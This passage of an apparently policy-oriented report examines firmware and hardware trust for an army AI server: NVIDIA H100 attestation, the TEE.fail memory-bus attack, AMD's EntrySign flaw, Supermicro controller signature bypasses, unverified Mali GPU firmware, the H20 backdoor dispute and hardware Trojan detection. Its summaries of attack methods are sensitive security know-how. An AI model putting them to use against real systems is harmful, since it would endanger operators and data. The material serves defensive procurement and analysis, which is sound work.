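The researchers disclosed all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team and recommended encrypting the exposed labels and signals. The paper includes no reply from NVIDIA and describes no way to forge an attestation report. The leaks would be a bigger concern in a rented cloud than at the headquarters, where the army runs the server itself.

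### Relying on NVIDIA at every step

NVIDIA describes attestation as proof that a GPU is genuine and runs "authentic NVIDIA firmware". That is a fair description, but as with any signed firmware, the army has to rely on NVIDIA's assurance that the code is sound.

NVIDIA writes the firmware, signs it, issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and decides what to revoke. NVIDIA says that hosting the reference values itself is an advantage because an intruder in the customer's network can't change them. This helps against a dishonest distributor or an insider at the headquarters, but not if the problem starts at NVIDIA.

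A thief who stole the key that NVIDIA uses to sign firmware could get altered firmware past the signature checks, but the firmware's hashes shouldn't match the reference values. To pass the whole check, the thief would also have to sign a false reference file with a different key and get it to the army. Using separate keys therefore helps against theft if NVIDIA stores them separately, but NVIDIA's management could order the use of both.

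Census Labs, a security firm, tested H100s in Google's cloud and reached a similar conclusion. The main checks worked as expected, but the firm noted that customers can't independently verify the firmware those checks depend on, and that the signing arrangements concentrate trust in the vendors.

DoD could reduce this dependence a little by having its offices compare the reference files they receive. A difference between two files for the same version might expose firmware made for one target. The comparison wouldn't reveal a flaw that NVIDIA shipped to everyone, and a buyer that distrusts the manufacturer gets little from attestation.

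The GPU's report also leaves out the model's weights and most of the server's other firmware. The CPU can produce its own signed report on the software in the confidential virtual machine, which can include the program that checks the weights before loading them. Together, the two reports and the integrator's signature on the weights would cover much more of the delivery than any one alone. But all three describe the code or files at the time of the check, so an attacker who later exploited a flaw in running firmware might leave every hash unchanged.

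### The TEE.fail attack

The GPU check relies on the CPU's protected area, where the checking software runs. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an attack on that area that researchers mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced in October 2025. The attack requires physical access to the server. The researchers placed a device between the CPU and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. They built the equipment from secondhand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

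The attack exploits a trade-off in the design of server CPUs. Their memory encryption always turns the same data at the same location into the same scrambled output, which gives an observer clues about the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that this simpler encryption lets a CPU protect terabytes of memory. The researchers used the clues to recover a key that supports Intel's attestation, from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false reports about any CPU.

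Without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU, the researchers took a genuine report from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own, alongside a forged CPU report. A customer would have seen two valid reports while the job ran with no protection. A valid GPU report therefore shows that a genuine GPU with approved firmware exists somewhere, but the customer needs a genuine CPU report to know that its own job is running on that GPU.

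Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks remain outside what its products are meant to stop. It also told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption in existing CPUs through an update. AMD took the same position on physical attacks in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no fix. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings, according to CyberInsider. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

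The chipmakers' position matches their technical documents, but it may surprise customers. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* notes that these products are supposed to protect data even from malicious insiders. Some insiders at a rented data center can open the server.

Physical access is much harder to get at a guarded headquarters. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, open the server and work on it without anyone noticing. The army also operates the machine itself, so it has less need for protection from the operator. A trusted administrator with time alone in the server room remains a risk, but cameras and a rule against working there alone would help.

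The greater danger to the army may come before delivery, when somebody at a warehouse could extract the CPU's key, close the server and ship it on. The server would work normally, and an accomplice could later use the key to make a substitute machine look genuine. The army would need tamper-evident seals and a custody log for the server as well as for the drive with the weights. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues more generally that physical custody needs to be proved separately, in addition to attestation.

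The technicians could also record the identity certificate of each GPU on arrival and accept later reports only from those eight. This would catch a report borrowed from an unknown GPU. Chuang and colleagues suggest a similar list for CPUs, made up of individual processors that users know to be in secure places.

For a hosted model, DoD can't inspect the room so easily. *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol that combines the chipmaker's attestation with a second proof from the data center's operator to show that the hardware is in a known facility. It also mentions a new Intel feature, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that addresses physical attacks. Both could expose a machine that is in a private garage rather than the secure data center where it is supposed to be, but DoD would still have to trust the operator's guards and staff.

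### Blackwell and the cost of confidential mode

On Hopper, later software lets several GPUs work together in a protected mode but doesn't encrypt the data they exchange. NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Blackwell, can encrypt that data. The army could largely avoid sending unencrypted data between its H100s by running a separate copy of its model on each one. The compressed model takes up 35 gigabytes, each GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, and NVIDIA now supports several confidential virtual machines on one server, with one GPU each.

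As of the driver release that Gu and colleagues checked, the H100 and Blackwell GPUs both still pass data through ordinary memory in encrypted form. NVIDIA plans to let the GPU reach the CPU's protected memory directly, which should make it harder to leave something unencrypted by mistake. Linux gained initial support for the link encryption and device authentication this relies on in February 2026. Gu and colleagues also saw signs in the driver code that SEC2 takes over some of the startup work in Blackwell, so parts of their account of the H100 may not apply to newer chips.

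Confidential mode costs little speed when engineers configure it well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200s, which are Blackwell GPUs:

| Job | Slowdown |
| --- | --- |
| Running a model on one GPU, with patched software | Under 1% |
| Running a large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
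| Running a large model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Running a model with poorly suited software or settings | 30–40% |

The patched test on one GPU used a compressed model with 72 billion weights, close to the army's in size.

Most of the delay comes from communication, since the GPU's calculations run at nearly full speed. Sending one command to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it. In a test that sent about 181 commands for every step of a model's output, each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. Bundling the commands reduced this to 1.04 times. Training is slower mainly because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

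These figures come from one machine, and both researchers work at Confidential.ai, whose name suggests an interest in the result. They note that NVIDIA has separately reported a similarly small slowdown. They assumed the security works, and they didn't time the attestation itself or the startup of the confidential virtual machine. Those delays would hardly matter to an army that restarts its server once a month, but they might matter to a cloud service that constantly starts new machines.

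NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin systems, the generation after Blackwell, extend confidential computing across the CPUs, GPUs and connections in a whole rack. This enlarges the protected area but doesn't by itself give buyers a source of reference values other than NVIDIA.

### Accelerators from AMD, Google and Amazon

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* calls NVIDIA's TEE platform the most mature aimed at AI. Competing platforms give an outside verifier less information or provide it in a different form.

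AMD comes closest to NVIDIA's arrangement because it sells accelerators that buyers can install on their own premises. It advertises signed startup firmware and device attestation for its Instinct MI350 series. An army considering these chips should ask for what it needs from NVIDIA, including published reference values and a way to check them offline. It should also see a working demonstration before signing a contract.

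Google's accelerators, called TPUs, mostly run in Google's own data centers. Google uses them in Private AI Compute, a protected service it announced in November 2025 for its consumer products. An ordinary cloud customer, though, doesn't get a report comparable to the H100's and depends largely on Google's internal checks of TPU firmware.

Amazon rents out its Trainium chips through its cloud. Its Nitro system can sign a report on the software that a customer's virtual machine started with, including on some machines with AI chips, but that isn't a report on the accelerator's firmware. NVIDIA seems to use Nitro itself, since the error codes for its remote attestation service include a failure to download a Nitro document. If DoD used a model hosted on Trainium, Amazon would be the chip's designer, its operator and the main source of evidence about it.

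## Firmware in the rest of an AI server

The H100's attestation report leaves out most of the other firmware in the army's server. *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* (July 2026) lists 26 firmware entries for the DGX H100, NVIDIA's own eight-GPU server. Seven of them are for the tray that holds the GPUs.

A few entries are alternatives, such as drives from different makers, and one covers identification data rather than code. Others cover several parts. The six power supplies share one entry, for example, although each Delta unit has three separately numbered pieces of firmware. The list names eight companies besides NVIDIA. An older edition, NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1*, has three entries for network cards that are missing from the July list, so a buyer would have to look up the firmware for those cards elsewhere.

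The guide gives versions and update times but doesn't cover signatures, measurements or reference values. In the table, "ask" marks information the army would have to get from the maker.

| Part | Who usually writes the firmware | Signed? | Can it report a measurement? | Public reference values? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs and the switches connecting them | NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
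| Processor microcode (corrections to the CPU's built-in instructions) | AMD or Intel | Yes | AMD's server chips can report a version | AMD publishes minimum versions |
| BIOS (code that starts the server) | Server maker, often using a specialist firm's code | Usually | Usually, through a security chip | Ask |
| Management controller | Server maker, often using a specialist firm's code | Usually | Ask | Ask |
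| Network cards | NVIDIA, Intel | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Chips that route data between CPUs and GPUs | Broadcom, Astera Labs | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Drives | Samsung, Micron, Kioxia | Ask | Some models can | Ask |
| Power supplies | Delta, LiteOn | Ask | Ask | Ask |

These parts don't all need the same scrutiny. Malicious firmware in a power supply could shut the server down but probably couldn't read the model. A drive's firmware handles the weights file, but checking the file's hash at loading should expose any change. The management controller is more dangerous. This small, separate computer on the main board lets administrators restart, monitor and update the server remotely, even when the server is off. If the army has time to question only two makers, it should question those of the management controller and the BIOS.

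### A signed list of parts

NIST has demonstrated a way to check that a computer arrives with the parts it left the factory with. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, also known as SP 1800-34, describe the procedure:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer's software records the machine's parts, including their makers, models and serial numbers.
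2. The manufacturer puts this list in a certificate, along with the identity of the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own permanent key. It then signs the certificate.
3. The buyer reads the certificate from the machine or downloads it from the manufacturer.
4. The buyer's software checks the signature and confirms that the machine contains the TPM named in the certificate. This stops someone from shipping a different machine with a genuine certificate.
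5. The software scans the machine and compares the parts it finds with the list.
6. The buyer adds the machine to its inventory and can repeat the comparison while the machine is in use.

If somebody at a warehouse replaced a listed part with one that had a different serial number, the comparison would show a mismatch.

The demonstration covered laptops from Dell, HP and Lenovo, servers from Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a server built on an Intel board, and three Seagate hard drives. It didn't include any GPUs or other accelerators, but the method allows a manufacturer to list them, so the army could ask for a certificate with the serial numbers of all eight GPUs.

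Diamond and colleagues gave the Intel software another machine's certificate and changed the parts of a virtual machine. The tools detected both. But the team didn't try to fool the tools as a skilled attacker would, and it warns that its analysis can't identify every weakness. For example, a counterfeit part could report a copied serial number.

The list of parts is also poor evidence about firmware, because altering the code on a genuine network card doesn't change the card's serial number. The Seagate drives came closest to solving both problems. Each drive proved its identity by signing a fresh challenge, then sent a signed report with hashes of its firmware. But the reference values for those hashes weren't public, and the project team received them privately. Diamond and colleagues left two broader solutions for later: signed lists of firmware hashes from manufacturers, and a standard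 called SPDM that lets individual parts communicate securely with the rest of the machine.

The Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise tools can check a server without an internet connection, which suits the headquarters. For the Intel system, someone would have to download the files elsewhere and bring them in.

The security company Eclypsium supplied the firmware scanner for the demonstration and now offers DoD a product for AI servers. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) claims that the product checks GPU firmware and compares firmware with a database of more than 15 million known-good hashes. This is a sales document with no test results, and the database's size doesn't show whether it covers the army's power supplies or data-routing chips. Before buying, the army could ask Eclypsium which of the 26 entries on NVIDIA's list its product can check. Eclypsium also claims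 to satisfy Section 1513, but nobody can confirm that until DoD publishes its requirements.

### EntrySign and AMD's processors

Signature checks can fail even when a manufacturer signs all its code. In September 2024, Google told AMD that five Google researchers had found a way to get altered microcode past the signature check in AMD's processors, a flaw they called EntrySign. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), it affects AMD processors from Zen 1 through Zen 5, including several generations of EPYC server chips.

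A signature normally covers a hash of the file, so its security depends on the hash function. AMD used CMAC as the hash function, but CMAC was designed for parties who share a secret key. Anyone who has the key can make an altered file that produces the same result as the genuine one, so the genuine signature will fit it too. Every processor needed the same key to check signatures, so extracting it from one chip could expose all the others.

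The key was already public. The security researcher Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, quotes Google's explanation that an old Zen 1 chip used an example key from a NIST publication. AMD kept using that key until at least Zen 4.

An attacker needs administrator access to the server to load malicious microcode, and would have to load it again at every start because it disappears when the power goes off. But AMD warns that malicious microcode could break the protection of confidential virtual machines, and the army would run its GPU checks inside one.

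AMD replaced CMAC with a secure hash function and gave the fix to its customers in December 2024. The two companies announced the flaw on February 3, 2025, but its existence had already become public in January, when the computer maker ASUS mentioned the fix on a download page. AMD added Zen 5 to its list of affected processors in April.

AMD can't deliver the complete fix directly to users, because each server maker has to include it in a BIOS update. Supermicro, for example, notified its customers in *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025). An army that skips the BIOS update will also miss later fixes. Ubuntu explains that the old check can't verify AMD's new signature format, so updated versions of Linux load the last compatible microcode, from October 2025, on machines without the BIOS update.

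On processors that support it, a confidential virtual machine can confirm the fix through the CPU's attestation report, and AMD publishes the minimum values to look for. The army would need to keep those values current. AMD (2026) disclosed more EPYC flaws in May, with new attestation values and fixes that are again delivered through server makers.

### Three rounds of fixes at Supermicro

Supermicro, a large server maker, had a different problem with its management controllers. NVIDIA's security researchers found that an attacker could install altered firmware on them despite the signature check, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how researchers at Binarly, a firmware security company, got around the fix. They also found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products.

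The signature covered only the parts of each update file listed in a table inside that file. The controller relied on this table without properly checking that it was genuine. An attacker could therefore change the table so that the check covered the original code while the controller installed different code.

Supermicro fixed both flaws, and Binarly got around those fixes too. The third round of patches came out in January 2026. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, concludes that it finally solved the problem, but has two reservations:

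- Supermicro kept the same signing keys, so the signatures on its old, flawed firmware are still valid. Other checks now block those versions.
- On one board, the new checks run in the controller's ordinary operating system instead of a protected area. An attacker who already controls that system might be able to bypass them.

Binarly sells software that it says detects these flaws, so it benefits from the publicity. But Supermicro confirmed the flaws and thanked Binarly for finding them. Supermicro lists more than 100 boards and other products that needed the January 2026 patches. It said it knew of no malicious use of the flaws.

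The attacks require administrator access to the controller. This requirement offers less protection during a purchase than in daily use, because the integrator, and perhaps a distributor, can have that access before the army does. Altered firmware could still be in place on delivery and give someone lasting control of the controller and the server. Reinstalling the firmware on arrival might not remove the altered code, which could interfere with the installation. The army could have a technician use separate equipment to write a clean copy directly to the controller's memory chip, but doing this for every server would be a lot of work.

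One of the boards had a root-of-trust feature meant to protect the controller as it started. Ivanov found that it checked only the first stage of the startup code, so altered code in a later stage still ran. A buyer who sees "root of trust" in a product description should ask which code the feature checks.

Even a perfect signature check wouldn't stop every attack on a controller. In June 2026, Supermicro disclosed a flaw that let someone with administrator access run commands through the controller's email settings. Because the firmware is genuine, a hash check might not reveal the attack.

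### Mali GPUs in small devices

A small drone can't carry a rack server, so it may run its model on a single chip that combines a processor with a modest GPU. Arm's Mali GPUs are very common in phones and also appear in embedded boards. Some Mali GPUs contain a small controller that schedules the GPU's work and has its own firmware.

*MOLE* (Lu, Deng et al., 2025) found that nothing verified this firmware. The driver loads it when the GPU starts, so an attacker who controls the operating system can substitute another version. In tests, altered firmware could write to memory that was supposed to be protected from the operating system. An attacker could use this access to read data or change a model's answers. In Banerjee and Aarne's example of a backdoored drone, someone has to tamper with the weights. On a drone with a vulnerable Mali GPU, altered firmware could change the results even if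 the weights were intact and their signature was valid.

The demonstrated attack defeated research designs for protecting GPU data, including StrongBox, CAGE and MyTEE. The same missing check could also affect a device without such protection, but an attacker who controls its operating system may not need to attack the firmware.

The firmware's route to users is also hard to trace. Arm gives it to chip and device companies under confidentiality agreements, and those companies pass it to developers. Some post it on GitHub, and Lu and colleagues warn that a developer could be tricked into downloading a fake copy there. The code is closed-source, so users can't inspect it. Lu and colleagues don't report a fix from Arm.

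Hasan (2025), in *FAARM*, proposes one. The manufacturer would sign each firmware file together with its version number. Whenever the driver wanted to load a file, the secure monitor, the most privileged software on the chip, would take over:

1. It hashes the firmware and checks the signature against a stored public key.
2. It compares the version with the last one it accepted and rejects older firmware.
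3. It writes the firmware into the GPU controller's memory and locks that memory, so that nobody can change the code after the check.
4. It saves the new version number.

The hash and signature check took 1.34 milliseconds on average, and the whole process took 1.56. Hasan compares this with a typical GPU startup time of more than 100 milliseconds. The check blocked all 50 attempts to load altered firmware and all 50 attempts to load an old version.

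Hasan ran all of this as a simulation in Google Colab, an online programming service, rather than on a Mali GPU, and kept the version number in an ordinary file. The timings therefore show that the cryptography is fast on a cloud computer, but not how long it would take on a drone. The perfect blocking rate mostly confirms that the program worked as written.

One of those rules needs correcting. As written, the check accepts only a version number higher than the last one it accepted, so a drone would load version 5 once and then reject it at the next start. To work, the check would also have to accept a number equal to the last one.

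Hasan writes that FAARM needs no hardware changes, but the strongest form of the lock requires memory the hardware can write-protect. Without such memory, the software can recheck the firmware before each protected job but can't fully prevent brief tampering when the device loses and regains power. The chip also needs tamper-resistant storage for the public key and version number, and a secure way for the monitor to write to the GPU controller's memory. Some chips may already have these features, but a chip without them would need a new design.

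Lu and colleagues point out that moving all the firmware-related code into the protected software would create many more places for mistakes. In the designs they studied, the protected software has about 5,000 lines of code and the firmware-related code has about 60,000. FAARM leaves the driver outside the protected software, but nobody has shown on a real chip how much code the monitor would need.

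FAARM also assumes that the attacker never has physical access to the device, which is a poor assumption for a drone that could crash behind enemy lines or pass through several repair shops. It checks the firmware only on the device itself. It doesn't send signed reports to an outside checker, as the H100 does, and Hasan leaves that for future work.

In the meantime, the army could ask the drone maker to include the GPU firmware in the files that the drone verifies at startup. This would protect the stored copy, but it wouldn't protect against an attacker who took over the operating system later. For a sensitive mission, the army could also look for a chip that already checks its GPU firmware, as the H100 does. AMD also doesn't allow modified firmware for its GPU scheduler, according to Lu and colleagues.

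### Updates and old versions

NVIDIA often releases new firmware for the DGX H100. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* covers the update from the December 2025 release to the March 2026 one, and the next release came in July. The update from March to July takes about 80 minutes if technicians update parts in parallel where possible, or 96 minutes if they update those in the main part of the machine one at a time. For some parts, NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* also requires cutting all power to the server, by hand or with external equipment.

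An hour and a half every few months is manageable, but keeping the checks in step with the updates is harder. If the new reference values arrive late, a correctly updated server fails its check. If the army accepts both old and new values indefinitely, an attacker can keep using a flawed old version. A sensible compromise would be to accept both for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, and then stop accepting the old values.

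An attacker may also be able to install an older version of the firmware over a newer one. In 2025, Ivanov could still do this on one Supermicro controller. A device can prevent this by refusing any version older than its current one, but then the army can't undo a faulty update, which is another reason to try updates on spare equipment first. Some Supermicro boards need an intermediate version before the January 2026 fix, so the headquarters' couriers would have to bring both files.

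### Parts that misreport and parts that change

A server's inventory of its own parts can omit a part that is still installed. Dell's *PowerEdge* explains that the board holding the H100 GPUs disappears from the management controller's inventory when the server is off, and the firmware update then fails because the software can't find the board. Technicians checking that inventory against a parts list could wrongly conclude that someone had removed the GPUs, so they should check it with the server on.

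Deliberate misreporting is harder to catch. Altered firmware on a network card can report whatever version number the technicians expect. They need a measurement from something the altered code can't control, such as a separate security chip or a root of trust inside the card. For parts with neither, the army has to rely on its supplier, the seals on the server and the custody log.

Repairs also cause mismatches, since a server with a replacement power supply no longer matches its factory certificate. Diamond and colleagues tried or described three ways to update the record:

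- The owner signs an additional certificate that lists only the changes.
- The owner sends the new list of parts to Intel's online service, which produces a new certificate.
- A Dell technician records the new parts, and Dell signs the updated list.

The additional certificate is the most practical option for the headquarters, because the army can sign it without an internet connection. But whoever holds the army's signing key could also approve a malicious part, so the person who installs a replacement shouldn't be able to approve it alone. The army should also buy spares from the server's suppliers and check the spares' firmware before it needs them.

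## The H20 dispute and buyers who do not trust the chipmaker

A signed report on a GPU's firmware is of little use to a buyer that suspects the chipmaker, since the chipmaker also supplies the reference values that the report is checked against. In July 2025, China's government publicly voiced suspicion that NVIDIA's H20 accelerator contained a backdoor, meaning a hidden way to control the chip rather than behavior trained into a model.

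### The summons and the denial

The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, but NVIDIA reduced its performance to comply with US export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over concerns that someone could track H20s and turn them off remotely, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025).

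The CAC's statement, quoted at length in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), gave two grounds: US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and shutdown technology was mature. The statement included no test results and no example of a chip being tracked or disabled. The summons was not a verdict, and Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that Chinese law doesn't usually treat a summons as a penalty.

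In August, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster described how a backdoor might work. Its suggestions, which Schneider and Zhang list in *H20 Hate From Official China*, included altered startup firmware, a shutdown triggered by physical conditions, and vulnerabilities hidden in updates to NVIDIA's CUDA software. All are possible in principle, but the account didn't show that the H20 had any of them.

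NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in off switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. The post recommends independent validation as good practice but doesn't name any outside laboratory that had examined the H20. Later in August, Tom's Hardware reported that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he hoped the company's response to the Chinese government would be sufficient. NVIDIA does not appear to have published that response.

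Both sides had other reasons for their positions. Schneider and Zhang suggest that Beijing may have wanted to help Huawei sell its own chips, push NVIDIA to lower its prices, or gain leverage in trade talks. NVIDIA wanted to keep its Chinese customers and to discourage Congress from requiring trackers.

Soon after the denial, Reuters reported that US officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Schneider and Zhang treat this as partial support for China's suspicions. The report does show that the US government was willing to track the hardware covertly. But officials added the devices to the shipments as separate objects, so they aren't evidence of a function inside NVIDIA's chips.

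### Chinese restrictions and the halt in sales

In September 2025, the CAC told companies including Alibaba to stop testing another NVIDIA chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). In November, Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) reported that new data centers with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The order also affected AMD and Intel, which suggests that Beijing wanted to support its own industry whether or not the H20 had a backdoor.

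The US began considering sales of the more powerful H200 case by case in January 2026. Chinese customs officials then told their agents that the chip was not allowed into China, according to NDTV's *China Blocks Nvidia H200 AI Chip Imports Despite US Export Clearance*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that several large Chinese internet firms had still obtained about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 waited in Hong Kong. On November 17, NVIDIA said it had stopped shipping these licensed chips to China, without saying why or for how long.

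The CAC does not appear to have published a finding on the H20. The allegation remains unproven, and NVIDIA hasn't released anything that would let an outsider rule it out.

The January rule required an outside laboratory to test the chips' performance and security before export. But the testing took place in the United States, so a Chinese buyer worried about American interference would have little reason to rely on it.

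### The Chip Security Act

The tracking proposal that the CAC mentioned has advanced in Congress. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says that chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, and that Commerce would study further safeguards. None of the reported provisions requires a remote off switch, but a buyer might worry that the study could lead to one.

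Congressional leaders have agreed to put the bill in the final defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, approved it on December 3, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass the act. The current version would require either location tracking or a way to monitor inventory.

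One proposed way to locate a chip is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 2 milliseconds of the request can't be more than 200 kilometers from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing its key or placing another device nearer that can sign for it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China but not to identify a building.

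NVIDIA had belonged to an industry group that called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reported that on November 30 NVIDIA announced it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers install an open-source program that reads data from their GPUs and sends it to a service run by NVIDIA. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the software works with the H20's generation but offers cryptographic attestation only on the two later generations. NVIDIA hasn't said when the requirement will start.

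This makes part of the CAC's claim more believable, since NVIDIA can evidently help locate its GPUs. But it doesn't show that the H20 has a secret tracker, because customers know about Fleet Intelligence and can read the code of the program they install.

The Chip Security Act could also matter to allied armies, because they import American accelerators. An army that keeps its server off the internet would need to know how its chips' location could be verified and who would receive that information. Monitoring inventory might suit it better, for example by letting an inspector check serial numbers on site.

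### What an independent check would take

NVIDIA can't prove that the H20 has no backdoor just by letting people use it. Suppose a chip shuts down when it receives one particular 128-bit number. A tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. An outside examiner would therefore need access to the firmware and the chip's design.

Reviewers would first need to read the source code for all the firmware, including the parts NVIDIA keeps closed. They could look for undocumented commands and for conditions that stop the chip from working. They could still miss a backdoor disguised as an ordinary mistake.

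Britain tried this with Huawei. From 2010, Huawei employees with British security clearances examined the company's telecommunications equipment at a center in Banbury. The center's oversight board, led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reported in 2018 and 2019 that it could give only limited assurance. Huawei's engineering was poor, and the reviewers struggled to confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. After years of access, they had found many flaws but had not settled whether anyone had planted one, though the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

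To avoid Britain's problem, the reviewers would next compile the source code and compare the result with the firmware that NVIDIA ships. Apart from the signature, the two files should match exactly. NVIDIA would have to provide its compiler and settings, and the reviewers would have to consider whether the compiler could insert code that isn't in the source. They would also have to repeat the comparison for every update. The boot code fixed in the chip is harder to check, because NVIDIA doesn't distribute it as a file.

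Reviewers could also run the chip in a closed laboratory and record its network traffic, power use and memory access. A data center GPU normally reaches the outside world through the server's network card, so reviewers could watch for unexpected messages there. They could change the clock, vary the temperature and cut the connection to see whether the chip stopped working. These tests might expose a regular tracking signal or a crude shutdown timer, but they would probably miss a backdoor triggered by a secret command.

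Keeping the server offline, as the imagined headquarters does, protects against a command sent over the internet. It wouldn't stop a shutdown set for a particular date, or a command that a courier unknowingly delivered with an update.

### Comparing a chip with its design files

Even if a chip's firmware is perfect, its circuits can contain a hardware Trojan, which is a deliberate, hidden change to their design. Researchers can look for a Trojan by removing the chip's layers, photographing the circuits with an electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the design files.

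Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), using chips from four manufacturing generations. One group made 40 small changes to the design files as stand-ins for Trojans, because it couldn't alter chips that already existed. The other group then searched for the mismatches between the files and the chips without knowing where they were.

| Manufacturing generation | Result |
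| --- | --- |
| 90 nanometers | Found every change |
| 65 nanometers | Found every change |
| 40 nanometers | Found every change |
| 28 nanometers | Missed three changes |

The group found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which engineers build a digital chip. These results are encouraging for older chips, but they come from one set of research chips, and the changes weren't working Trojans designed to evade this test.

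An H100 is much harder to check because it has 80 billion transistors and is made on a process several generations newer than 28 nanometers, with smaller features. If it had a billion standard cells, which is only a rough guess, the same false alarm rate would produce over 300,000 alarms. Reviewing them at one a minute would take a single analyst nearly three years of full-time work, which a government could pay for. The missed changes are more worrying, since all three were on the tested chip with the smallest features.

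Imaging also destroys the chip. If someone had altered one of the army's eight GPUs, imaging one at random would give a 1 in 8 chance of picking the altered one. Buying extra GPUs for imaging would help more against a change made to every chip than against one aimed at a single customer.

The comparison also depends on trustworthy design files. Like DoD's accreditation of chip factories, it guards against tampering during manufacture. But if NVIDIA had put a backdoor in the design, the chip would still match the files. A buyer that distrusts NVIDIA would need experts to examine the design itself. Some Trojans also leave the visible layout almost unchanged. In 2013, Becker and colleagues described one that alters only the doping, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. Finding it takes more specialized imaging.

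### Caliptra and outside firmware reviews

Publishing the design of the most sensitive part of a chip would reduce the work reviewers have to do. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began doing this in 2022 with Caliptra, an open root of trust that chip companies can build into their products. Caliptra measures the code a chip loads, protects the chip's identity keys and signs attestation reports. Anyone can read its circuit design and firmware.

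Caliptra also lets the chip's owner, as well as the manufacturer, approve Caliptra's own firmware. If an accelerator offered this option, the army could stop the manufacturer from replacing that firmware without the army's consent.

By 2026, a second major version of Caliptra was available, with signatures designed to resist quantum computers. The H100 predates Caliptra and uses NVIDIA's closed design, so a buyer has to ask whether a newer accelerator includes Caliptra. Even if it does, the published design doesn't prove that the factory built the chip correctly. Caliptra can measure the rest of the chip's firmware, but that firmware can stay closed, and its maker still has to supply the reference values.

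In 2023, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center designs, started the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) program to have outsiders review closed firmware. The device maker hires an approved security firm and shows it the source code. The firm publishes a short signed report with the firmware's hash and any serious flaws that remain. A buyer can then check whether its device runs the version the firm reviewed, while the code stays confidential.

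S.A.F.E. was operating in 2026, but it is voluntary, and each review covers only particular firmware versions. The army should look for a report on the exact version it will run, then ask what the reviewers examined and whether they built the hashed file themselves. The maker chooses and pays the reviewer, which weakens the review for a buyer that suspects the maker. China could ask for a Chinese reviewer, but NVIDIA might refuse to show its code to one, and US export rules might prevent NVIDIA from doing so.

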